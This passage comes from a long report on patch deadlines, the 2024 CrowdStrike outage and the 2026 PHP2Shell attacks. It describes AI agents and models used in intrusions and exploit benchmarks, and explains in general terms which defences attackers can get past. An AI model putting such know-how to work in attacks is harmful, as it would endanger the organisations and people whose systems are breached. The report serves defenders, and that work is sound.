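Edwards compared federal agencies with other organisations using Bitsight's scans of more than a million organisations, which can detect about a fifth of the catalogue's flaws from outside. On average, agencies fixed 63% more of the catalogued flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met the deadline 53.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations.

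This comparison has no earlier baseline, and agencies might have been faster anyway because they have central dashboards and CISA scans their networks from outside. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a 2023 CISA post by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports changes over time. Since November 2021, the share of catalogued flaws still open after 45 days had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning. The second group had the list and the scans but no obligation to fix the flaws, so the difference between the two falls is a rough measure of what the obligation added.

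The comparison is rough. The second group volunteered, CISA was assessing its own programme, and the post reports how much the figures fell but not where they started. If agencies began with more old flaws, they had more easy ones to clear. I would still be surprised if the deadlines had no effect, because agencies did much better in two quite different sets of data.

The catalogue seems to have sped up fixes even at organisations that had no duty to follow it. In Bitsight's data, half of catalogued flaws were fixed within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. This gap seems to overstate the catalogue's effect, because catalogued flaws are more often critical and organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. Among critical flaws alone, catalogued ones were fixed 2.6 times as fast as others, while among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference.

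The same evidence gives reason to doubt that agencies will meet the new deadlines. Two years into the 2021 directive, they were still missing nearly half of their one-week deadlines for critical flaws on the machines most open to attack. The new table sets a three-day deadline and, in the worst cases, also requires an investigation.

### Where the days go

Installing a patch on one machine usually takes minutes, but the work around it takes days. First, someone has to know which machines run the affected software. The new directive requires agencies to continuously identify and tag every machine reachable from outside, because they cannot apply the deadlines without that list. Next, someone has to find out who is responsible for each machine. Experts told Bitsight that security teams often find the flaws but depend on a separate IT department to install the patches. Larger organisations in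 the study were more exposed but fixed flaws faster, and Edwards attributes their speed to better knowledge of their own equipment and clearer plans.

Once staff have found the machines and their owners, they test the fix, wait for a change window (an agreed time when they may interrupt a service), install the fix, restart the machines and check that everything still works. In a hypothetical but ordinary schedule, finding the machines and their owners takes two days, testing takes three, waiting for the next weekly change window takes up to seven, and installing, restarting and checking take one. The total is up to 13 days, which just fits a two-week deadline.

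Automation helps most at the start. Software can match a new flaw against an up-to-date inventory within minutes, look up CISA's published answers and send a work order to the right team. In the example, this cuts 13 days to 11. To reach three days, the organisation also has to give up the weekly window and cut testing to about a day, and both steps depend on how much disruption it will accept. The decision is easier for systems that can take patches without a restart or move users to a second server during one, but a hospital with one server for its laboratory results has neither option.

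Testing is the step people are most tempted to skip, but skipping it is risky. PaperCut's rushed first patches broke sign-on for some customers, and a faulty update sent to every machine at once can cause a widespread outage, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. AI may shorten testing for common office software, because a program can try out the main functions overnight, but it helps much less when a test needs the real equipment.

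### Shorter deadlines or better ranking

The main argument for short deadlines is that they can get fixes installed after the first attack but before a mass campaign. In CISA's older figures, attackers had used half of exploited flaws within two days and a quarter only after 28, so cutting the deadline from 14 days to three could put it before the first attack for less than a quarter of them. For PaperCut, a deadline three days after the first patch would have fallen about a day and a half before the mass campaign, but the actual federal deadline fell well after it.

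CISA thinks agencies can meet the three-day deadline because it applies to so few flaws. At one large agency it studied, 1% of flaws fell in the three-day class and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The time saved by deferring fixes should more than cover the urgent ones, provided the same people can do both kinds of work.

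Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA and co-wrote its 2023 post, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Both could be right about the burden even if CISA is right about the 1%, because a single urgent flaw in a widely used product sets off the whole three-day routine at every agency that has it, including the small ones.

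AI worsens a weakness in ranking flaws. The lowest class in the table assumes that an internal flaw can wait if it has no known attacks and exploiting it is hard to automate. That was reasonable when few people could write exploits, but these conditions can now change quickly because agents like those in the PaperCut campaign can do much of the work that used to make an exploit hard to automate. Ranking each flaw separately also misses the risk that attackers will chain several modest flaws together, which CISA warned about in 2021.

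The catalogue can also lag behind attacks. CISA says it adds a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence of exploitation, but that evidence can arrive late, as it did with Copy Fail. Wiley points out that the guidance does not deal with flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no patch.

In those cases, the useful deadline is for cutting off access, which a prepared organisation can do within hours. Wright, of the consultancy Gate 15, advises setting up quick mitigations before the next emergency, since patching may take days or weeks. An organisation might write the firewall rule in advance, decide who can approve it at night, and find out which services it would break. For many flaws, the new directive allows more time to patch once a machine is off the public internet. Even then, it asks for a patch within three days if the flaw is in the catalogue and an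 attacker could automate an attack that takes full control.

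## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: the cost of updating everything at once

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers and crashed about 8.5 million of them. No attacker was involved. Short deadlines, such as the three days US agencies now get to fix the most dangerous flaws, push organisations to install updates sooner and test them less, and the outage shows how much damage a faulty update can do.

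CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack, and the update gave it new rules for spotting them. Although the update was not strictly a patch, CrowdStrike sent it to everyone at once because attackers move fast, which is also why people want patches installed quickly.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The Falcon program on each computer, called the sensor, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where it can monitor every new process and file and block malicious ones. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it also loads early in the startup sequence to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. But an error inside the kernel can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

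CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor's code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules went to all customers at once, including those using older sensor versions, presumably because the rules are data and not code.

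In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The definition of this type listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because the first four rules CrowdStrike released all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The automated tests and the stress test also used the wildcard.

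On 19 July, one of two new rules required a specific match in the 21st field. The tool that checks rules before release was built to expect 21 values from the sensor, so it passed the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were offline for that whole period were not affected. The release came just after midnight in New York, when many American office computers were probably off, so a midday release might have done much more damage.

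The withdrawal did not help many of the machines that had already crashed, because they crashed again at each restart before they could download the corrected file. Tully, Rao and colleagues note in a medical study of the outage that staff had to repair affected computers by hand, one at a time. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024) mention in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* that some owners recovered their machines by restarting them repeatedly. If the average repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

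Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike, and a Georgia judge let most of the case proceed. Her ruling, quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, repeats Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike's own account makes that very plausible, because the crash came the next time Windows sent the sensor a notice of the relevant kind, which happens all the time on a working machine.

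### Flights, hospitals and emergency calls

The 8.5 million figure is an estimate from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, including nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Five US airlines grounded flights. Most recovered over the weekend, but Delta still cancelled hundreds of flights the following Monday, about two thirds of that day's cancellations worldwide. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in total.

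*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The team was already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware attacks, so it had data from before and during the outage. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% had outages of more than two days. The network scans cannot show whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient came to harm. A few hospitals would also show up as disrupted on any ordinary day, but one of the two kinds of scan found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about 6 on a normal day, which is hard to explain except by the CrowdStrike outage.

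In Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach 911 during the outage, but operators had to work without their computerised dispatch systems. In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, 911 calls had problems, and officials gave out other numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) also records that firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, stopped receiving dispatch information in their vehicles. The telephone networks kept working throughout.

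### Counting the losses

The most quoted estimate of the outage's cost, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance firm Parametrix and covers only direct losses at Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks it down by sector, including $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. The average airline lost $143 million and the average manufacturer $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024).

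These figures are modelled, and Delta's reported losses provide a rough check on them. The airline expected to lose $380 million in revenue and incur $170 million in extra costs, according to a regulatory filing reported by Fortune (2024). Together, that is nearly two thirds of Parametrix's total for all the airlines. Delta was by far the worst-hit airline, so the two figures could both be right, but the total seems more likely to be too low than too high. It also leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and nearly everyone outside the United States.

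Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses it estimated, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. Fortune (2024) reported other estimates of insured losses from the broker Guy Carpenter ($0.3 billion to $1 billion) and the risk analysts CyberCube ($0.4 billion to $1.5 billion). Many policies pay only for losses above a large deductible, and some cover accidents less fully than attacks.

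### The arithmetic of staged release

The standard protection against a bad update is staged release, which means sending the update to a small group first and widening the group if no problems appear. Suppose a software maker has a million machines to update. It updates 1% of them, waits, extends the update to 10%, waits again, and then updates the rest. The table compares two waiting times with updating every machine at once. In this example, the bad update breaks every machine that receives it, and the maker stops the rollout as soon as the fault shows.

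| | All at once | Two-hour waits | 24-hour waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last machines updated after | 0 hours | 4 hours | 48 hours |
| Machines broken if the fault shows within an hour | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Machines broken if the fault shows after 20 hours | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Average exposure if an exploit appears after 12 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | 33.5 hours |
| Average exposure if attackers already have one | 0 hours | 3.8 hours | 45.4 hours |

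The first wait accounts for 11.9 of the average 33.5 hours, because it leaves 99% of machines open from hour 12 to hour 24. The second adds 21.6 hours by leaving 90% open for another day. Most of the exposure therefore comes from the second wait, when the maker has already seen the update run safely on 10,000 machines for a day.

The fault in CrowdStrike's update appeared almost immediately. Two-hour waits between groups would have limited the crashes to the first group, perhaps 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, and would have delayed the new rules by only four hours. Long waits are necessary for faults that take longer to appear.

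Whether a two-day rollout is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the flaw is. Suppose one update in a thousand breaks everything it touches, and a crash does as much harm as a break-in. With 24-hour waits, staging spares each machine a risk of about 0.1%, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attacker reaching that machine during the extra 33.5 hours is below 0.1%. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, the threshold drops to 0.01%. For most patches, the risk is probably below even the lower threshold, because attackers never use most flaws. For the PaperCut patch, it would have been far above the threshold if the mass campaign, which got into nearly half of the exposed servers, had begun on the first day. The campaign actually began late enough that a two-day rollout starting with the first patch would have finished more than two days before it.

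Staged rollouts carry a risk for security patches that they do not carry for detection rules. The first 1% of machines to get a patch can include an attacker's, and attackers can now use a patch to find the flaw it fixes so quickly that long waits for the other 99% are becoming riskier. Software makers could respond by staging patches over hours and watching the first group closely.

A small first stage is also less likely to catch a fault in a small organisation. In a hospital with 1,000 computers, 1% is ten machines. A fault that affects one computer in twenty has a 60% chance of missing all ten. A first stage of 100 machines would almost certainly reveal it, but about five of them would go down, and one of those might run the laboratory.

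### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the specific error within days by adding a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It also began testing every field with non-wildcard values. More importantly, it now releases detection rules in stages, collecting data from the machines after each stage before moving to the next, and customers can decide when and where to install them. Some customers will delay new rules and so go without the newest protection for a while.

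Moving security software out of the Windows kernel is harder. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows needed significant further work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver. In June 2025 Microsoft announced a private preview of a platform for security products that run outside the kernel, where a similar error should crash the product but not Windows. It also announced a recovery feature that lets a computer fetch a repair over the network when it cannot start. In 2024 this would have avoided many of the visits to individual machines.

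Microsoft has also tried to make patches take effect sooner by using hotpatches, which change Windows while it is running and don't need a restart. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, explains that administrators typically give people three to five days after installation before forcing a restart, which can use up a three-day federal deadline. Four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each told Microsoft that hotpatching had halved the time they needed to patch 90% of their machines. Starting in May 2026, Microsoft turned hotpatching on by default for eligible devices that its update service manages, though administrators can opt out.

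The benefit in 2026 was smaller than planned. Four of the seven monthly updates from May to November needed a restart, but Microsoft had scheduled only two, in July and October, because hotpatching needs a full update every quarter as a new starting point. The September fixes required a restart because they changed parts of Windows that cannot change while it runs, according to Microsoft's *September 08, 2026—Baseline* (2026). Microsoft's *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) describes the June restart as a routine refresh, while the notice in itelio's *June 2026 Windows security update requires restart for hotpatch-enabled devices* (2026) attributes it to a flaw that somebody had published outside coordinated disclosure.

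Hotpatching also removes an accidental safeguard. When people restart their computers over several days, a bad patch takes effect gradually, and the first people affected can warn the rest. A hotpatch takes effect on installation, so organisations that use hotpatching have an even greater need to roll out updates in deliberate stages.

### How often patches break things

Security updates caused noticeable problems on some Windows machines in at least three of the first eleven months of 2026. Engadget's *Microsoft issues emergency fix after a security update* (2026) reported that after the January update, some PCs restarted instead of shutting down and others lost remote log-in. In September, some company laptops could not connect to their employer's network, according to a MalwareTips forum post relaying a Microsoft alert. The November hotpatch for Windows Server 2025 could crash a server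 when certain network routes expired. Microsoft fixed that with another hotpatch on 25 November, about two weeks after the original, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* (2026).

An administrator can't work out the odds of failure for one machine from a list of incidents, because reports of this kind tend to give the number of machines affected only as "some". All three faults also depended on a particular setup, such as a certain security feature or type of network connection, so a small first group of updated machines could easily have missed them.

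The number of fixes is growing, which leaves more room for mistakes. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes 1411 Security Vulnerabilities And 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities In October 2026*, counted 1,411 in one month. Counts for November differ, but Nair and TechyGeeksHome's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) both put the total above 1,000. Many of these fixes are for products other than Windows. The Windows fixes arrive in a single monthly update, so if one of them breaks an organisation's remote access, the organisation has to remove the whole update or live with the fault until Microsoft repairs it.

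AI could help most with testing. A tool that wrote a test for every field would have exposed CrowdStrike's mismatch, and one that compared the definition with the code might have found it without running the code. But there seem to be few public measurements of AI-assisted patch testing, and automatic checks can miss errors, as they did in Team Atlanta's experiment. CrowdStrike's rule also passed its automatic check, because the check contained the same wrong assumption as the rule.

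### Why operational technology has less room for error

Someone whose office computer fails can borrow another one, but when a controller fails, a pump may stop or a freezer may warm up. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia updated software on a computer in the plant's business network. When the computer restarted, it reset data on a control system. The gap in the data looked like a fall in cooling water and triggered an automatic shutdown that lasted 48 hours. The safety systems worked correctly, and the update was not meant for the control system.

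The 2024 outage mostly spared physical processes. Some factories and ports closed briefly, but manufacturers had the smallest average loss in Parametrix's estimate. One likely reason is that few industrial controllers run Windows or security software like Falcon. This protects them from a bad Falcon update, but it also leaves them without software that detects intruders.

Staged release also works poorly in industrial plants, because it depends on having so many similar machines that losing the first few does not matter. A waterworks with two identical pump controllers has to update at least half of them in the first stage. Operators with a spare controller can test the update on it, but a bench test does not reproduce the conditions of a running plant. Many updates also need a restart, which may have to wait months for a planned shutdown.

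Waiting months to update is often the right choice for a controller that outsiders cannot reach, because the risk of attack in that time is low. If the same controller is connected to the internet, an attack may come within days, but the update could stop the pumps. The quickest solution is usually to disconnect the controller from the internet and schedule the update for the next shutdown.

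## Defending without a patch: the PHP attacks of 2026 and tests on hardened software

An owner can disconnect a pump controller from the internet and update it months later, but a public website has to stay reachable. Its owner needs defences that work until the flaw is patched. Mosk cites a finding that zero-days stay unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone detects an attack.

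In October 2026, attackers began trying out two flaws in the web language PHP before the fix came out. The day after the fix, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services still ran affected versions. A week later, about two dozen break-ins on real machines had been reported, nearly all from one campaign. Most owners had not patched, so something else was protecting them.

### A leak before the fix

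PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language surveyors can identify, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. Researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz found them in August, working with an OpenAI project called Patch the Planet. PHP's developers planned to release fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. On 20 October a pseudonymous user of the discussion forum Hacker News posted some of the details. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they could install the patch.

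CJ Moses of Amazon then reported that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the leak. The attempt reached one of Amazon's decoy servers through a commercial service that hides the user's address. The table combines Amazon's dates with those in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) and news reports.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
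|---|---|
| 17 Oct | First known attempt, on an Amazon decoy |
| 20 Oct | Details leak on a public forum |
| 20 Oct, 21:57 | First attempt on an OffSeq decoy, 16 hours before the fix |
| 21 Oct, 02:00 to 08:00 | Several different attackers try Amazon's decoys |
| 21 Oct, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the fix |
| 23 to 24 Oct | Most of the attacks in a campaign against firewalls |
| 26 Oct | CISA adds the flaws to its catalogue |
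| 28 Oct, 05:14 | First success against a GreyNoise decoy |

Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody with advance notice may have leaked them, or another AI model may have found the same bugs. Anthropic expects the latter to happen increasingly often, but one unexplained attempt is weak evidence for that. The case does show the risk of keeping flaws private for a long time. The developers had up to about 80 days between discovery and release. A 30-day deadline like Anthropic's would have run out by the end of September, though it's unclear whether PHP's few maintainers could have had a good fix ready by then.

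Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the fix was released, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after, and then millions.

### What a decoy server can show

A honeypot is a decoy server that a security company puts on the internet for attackers to find. It has no real users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. Decoys can therefore show when an attack happened and capture the attacker's tools, sometimes before defenders know about the flaw. On 24 September, a decoy in GreyNoise's network recorded an attempt to use an unpublished flaw in Citrix remote-access equipment, and the company's software labelled it malicious even though no rule for that flaw existed. Between 3 October and 5 November, according to Moses, Amazon's decoys received requests from attackers' AI agents that contained the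 agents' working memory from other campaigns.

Many decoys only imitate the software, though, so nobody can break into them. OffSeq used such decoys and reported that they could capture attempts and tools but no successful exploitation. Amazon likewise said it was unclear whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real system. The attempt on 17 October therefore shows that somebody knew what to target, but not that they had a working exploit.

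Other decoys run the real, vulnerable software and record what happens. GreyNoise had some of these, and by the evening of 28 October it had logged 209,276 exploitation attempts from all its sensors and two successes. Most of the attempts used bad copies of published code, so the success rate of about one in 100,000 is a poor guide to the odds for a working exploit. Both successes came from a single address, whose exploit suited the machine. Each took nine web requests, over 17 seconds the first time and 10 seconds the second.

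A decoy would also rarely, if ever, detect attackers who choose their victims. The security firm CYFIRMA described a campaign, which it linked with moderate confidence to North Korea, whose operators had listed 216 vulnerable machines in government, finance, aviation and other sectors. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), the operators scanned slowly from 21 hijacked computers and stopped using any that a target blocked.

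Two companies retracted claims after confusing attempts with break-ins. Sophos reported a successful exploitation, then said it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. Unit 42 had described an attack on a European government agency in which the intruder, apparently an AI agent, obtained password hashes and two-factor login secrets within two hours. It later said it could not confirm that the attacker had used the PHP flaws to get in. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had better evidence, from a decoy that recorded commands running on a real copy of PHP. Marcus Hutchins of the security firm Expel called it "by far the highest quality confirmation" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

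### Why so few servers fell

The PHP flaws are memory errors that can let a specially built request make the program write data where it should not. To use this to take control of the program, an attacker usually has to know where particular code and data sit in memory. Operating systems make this difficult by placing them at random locations, a protection called address space layout randomisation (ASLR).

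Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck called many of the published exploits "garbage and nonfunctional" (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Those that did work needed an unusual PHP set-up. McIntyre's own team found a way to bypass ASLR, which he described as far from trivial. By late October, Wiz knew of private exploits that worked against a variety of targets, but it had still found no public exploit that worked on an arbitrary server.

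Busy servers also had some accidental protection. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) relays computer scientist Steve Bagley's explanation that the attack depends on the server handling several requests in a predictable arrangement. This arrangement is easy to get on a test machine, but other visitors keep disturbing it on a busy site.

Patching contributed much less in the first days. On 22 October the scanning company Censys counted about 1 million services on a fixed version, compared with the 41 million on affected ones. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that nearly 30 million had still not been updated two weeks after the release. If the two counts are comparable, somewhat more than a quarter of servers had the fix by then. By comparison, perhaps half of the exposed PaperCut servers were safe within five days. The real share for PHP is probably higher, since Linux distributions often add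 a fix to an old version without changing its main version number. Some owners had no official release to install, because PHP no longer supports version 8.1 or older. OffSeq lists fixes for three of those versions, but only as source code.

PaperCut's flaws were not memory bugs, so ASLR was irrelevant and the same steps worked on nearly every server. This is probably the main reason one attacker entered 440 print servers in under two days, while far more attackers trying the PHP flaws got into few machines. The PHP case is therefore only limited reassurance, because memory protections do nothing against flaws such as missing permission checks, which the Glasswing companies also found in growing numbers.

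### Twenty-four firewalls

The exception was a campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reconstructs it from files the attackers left behind. Some firewalls use PHP for their management web page. Their owners have to wait for the firewall's maker to ship a new version of PHP, so PHP's fix of 21 October did not reach these machines directly.

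According to Greig (2026), *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, the attackers used a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls. They narrowed these to about 5,000, kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and then selected 240 that matched their exploit. They got into 24 of them, though Dream's headline count is 25 servers. On 22, they left a hidden page that would let them return and did nothing more. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation, and took login details and a full list of its users and groups. One of the firewalls they attacked crashed and did not recover.

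The exploit was private, and the attackers had built it in a laboratory for this one product. If they started from the leak, they built it in three or four days, but nobody knows when they started. Dream found Claude Code installed on their machines, along with signs of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and an AI tool for offensive security. This suggests AI helped, but it is unclear with which parts.

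Nearly all of this rests on one company's reading of the attackers' files. Dream, which sells security products, did not name the firewall's maker and could not determine the full extent of the compromise. CISA declined to comment on the report. Hutchins, who has followed the PHP attacks closely, thought the activity matched that of a known Chinese group that targets firewalls and similar devices.

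CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch, five days after most of the attacks had ended.

### What each control blocks

Execution control covers several protections that block different steps of an attack, and an owner who has one of them can easily overestimate how much it protects.

| Control | What it blocks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted programs | Any program the owner has not approved | Misuse of approved programs |
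| Sandbox | A hijacked program reaching anything outside its own compartment | Flaws in the sandbox or the system beneath it |
| Least privilege | A hijacked program doing what its account may not do | Flaws that raise the account's rights |
| Memory protections | Turning a memory error into control of a program | Exploits built for one exact set-up, and flaws with no memory error |
| Default refusal of outbound connections | Calling back to the attacker, fetching tools, sending out data | Traffic to approved destinations, and access from outside through the normal entrance |

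A list of permitted programs stops most malware, because the system refuses to start a new program that isn't on the list. It would have helped less against PHP2Shell. In both successful attacks that GreyNoise recorded, the web server started a command shell, a standard tool that most servers include and that a loosely written list would allow. The hidden pages that attackers plant are a similar problem, because the web server carries out their instructions itself and is already an approved program. To stop these attacks, the list has to cover scripts as well as programs, and it has to restrict which programs can start others, since a web server rarely has a good reason to open a shell.

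Least privilege means giving each program only the rights it needs. PHP normally runs under an account with few rights, so an attacker who hijacks it gets only those rights. This limited the firewall attackers. Kfir Fleischer of Dream told Greig that PHP2Shell let them run commands but did not give them full control, so they added an exploit for a known flaw in the Linux kernel. PaperCut's default set-up on Windows has no such limit, so an intruder there did not need a second flaw to control the machine.

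A sandbox goes further by limiting what a program can reach, even if its account has broader permissions. Web browsers rely heavily on sandboxes because they constantly run untrusted code. Containers provide weaker isolation because all containers on a machine share one kernel, which is why Copy Fail let intruders escape them.

Blocking outbound connections by default takes the least effort of the five for most servers and is possibly the most underrated. A server that answers visitors has to accept incoming connections, but it starts few of its own, perhaps to a payment company and a source of updates. In GreyNoise's two successes, the hijacked server first connected out to the attacker. A firewall rule allowing only approved destinations would have stopped that connection. A filter that only checks website names would probably have missed it, because the server connected directly to a numerical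 address. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the same gap in name filtering when it explains why it layers several imperfect controls.

The rule would not have evicted the firewall attackers, though. Their hidden pages relied on visits from outside, which look much like ordinary use of the management page to a network filter. Closing that page to the internet would have kept the attackers out without any of the five controls.

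### Tests without the protections, and without defenders

Most of the published tests of AI exploit-writing leave out some of these protections, so they are better evidence about the models than about the defences. In the most quoted test, Anthropic asked its models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. But Anthropic ran the engine without the browser's sandbox. In the real Firefox, an attacker who takes over the engine is still confined by the sandbox and needs another flaw to escape.

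ExploitBench, which the US government's AI testing centre uses, tests how well a model can develop exploits in controlled environments and reports the share of attack goals it reaches. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best model that Anthropic then sold to the public, scored 38.1. In these tests, the model can study the target for as long as it needs. Much of the difficulty in exploiting the PHP flaws was that real servers differ and the attacker can't see how each one is set up. The firewall attackers avoided this problem by choosing a product whose copies are nearly identical.

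The UK's AISI tested whole attacks on a simulated corporate network it built, where an intruder needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. No earlier model had completed all 32. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year before.

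With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The bigger limitation is that the networks had no active defenders to detect the intruder or respond to it.

A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose every step is equally hard and a failed step ends the attack. A 30% chance of finishing all 32 steps then means about 96% success at each one. (This would give an average of 18 completed steps, not far from the 22 that the institute saw.) Now add defenders who have a 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step. The chance of finishing is

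0.30 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.06

If the defenders notice each step 10% of the time, the attacker's success rate falls to about 1%. Even defenders who miss 19 steps out of 20 stop four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, because a long attack gives them many chances to notice it. These figures assume that defenders act as soon as they notice a step, which is optimistic, particularly at night in an organisation with a small security team. An attacker with a 6% success rate who can run agents against 440 organisations in parallel still takes over about 26 of them.

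Real campaigns do involve some defenders, though they are a poor substitute for a controlled test. Security software blocked some steps of the PaperCut campaign. The agent that Unit 42 watched at the European agency worked quickly through passwords and internal directories, then tried to become administrator of the whole network. Unit 42 did not say that it succeeded. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop an attacker who reaches the password store in two hours.

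### Barriers that cost effort and barriers that forbid

Some of these controls make an attack laborious, while others block an action outright. ASLR mostly adds work, since an attacker can still succeed by finding out or guessing where things are in memory. A rule that refuses outbound connections blocks an action. AI reduces the work an attack takes, so one would expect it to weaken controls like ASLR more than controls like the connection rule, which should hold.

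An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose each new attempt at an exploit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a barrier. A skilled person with time for 20 attempts succeeds about 2% of the time, while a model that makes 2,000 attempts succeeds about 86% of the time. If the barrier instead forbids the action and has no flaw, every attempt fails, whether there are 20 or 2,000. If there is a 5% chance that such a barrier contains a flaw the model can find, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 5%, however much computing power they buy.

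The PHP attacks fit the first half of this reasoning fairly well. ASLR stopped attackers who relied on published code for at least a week, but a specialist firm got past it within two days of the patch, and one group of attackers had a working exploit for the product it targeted at about the same time. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing company Cobalt, told Greig that defenders should treat the quiet period as "borrowed time". Hutchins pointed out that a scanner that identifies vulnerable servers remotely already existed, so attackers could have target lists ready when a general exploit appears.

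The second half is less certain because barriers are also software, and AI can search them for flaws. Better models therefore raise the 5% in the example. Copy Fail, which an AI tool helped find, defeated both least privilege and containers. Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers because each has its own kernel. But in April 2026, Calif's *MAD Bugs* (2026), a series that pairs AI models with human experts, described how to escape two virtual machine programs.

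The firewall campaign is an even more awkward case because the attackers compromised the barrier itself. The filtering rules may have been sound, but the attackers got in through the firewall's management page, which was written in PHP, and took over the machine that enforced the rules.

This suggests judging a barrier by how much of its code an attacker can reach, as well as by whether it blocks an attack or only delays it. If a separate device drops the web server's outgoing traffic, an intruder on the server has very little code to attack, as long as they can't reach the device's management page. They have far more to attack in a Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and hundreds of entry points. AI tools could also find the last few serious bugs in a small barrier such as a sandbox, and defenders would keep that gain permanently, as Schneier argues about software in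 general. Beale's figures show no sign of that happening yet for the kernel.

Layers of defence help only to the extent that they fail independently. If two barriers each have a 5% chance of failing, an attacker gets past both 0.25% of the time, provided the failures are unrelated. In practice they are often related. An organisation that is late with one update tends to be late with others, and the firewalls that ran a vulnerable PHP also ran a vulnerable kernel. A second layer that does not depend on patching, such as refusing the connection, therefore protects better than a second piece of software that has to be kept up to date.

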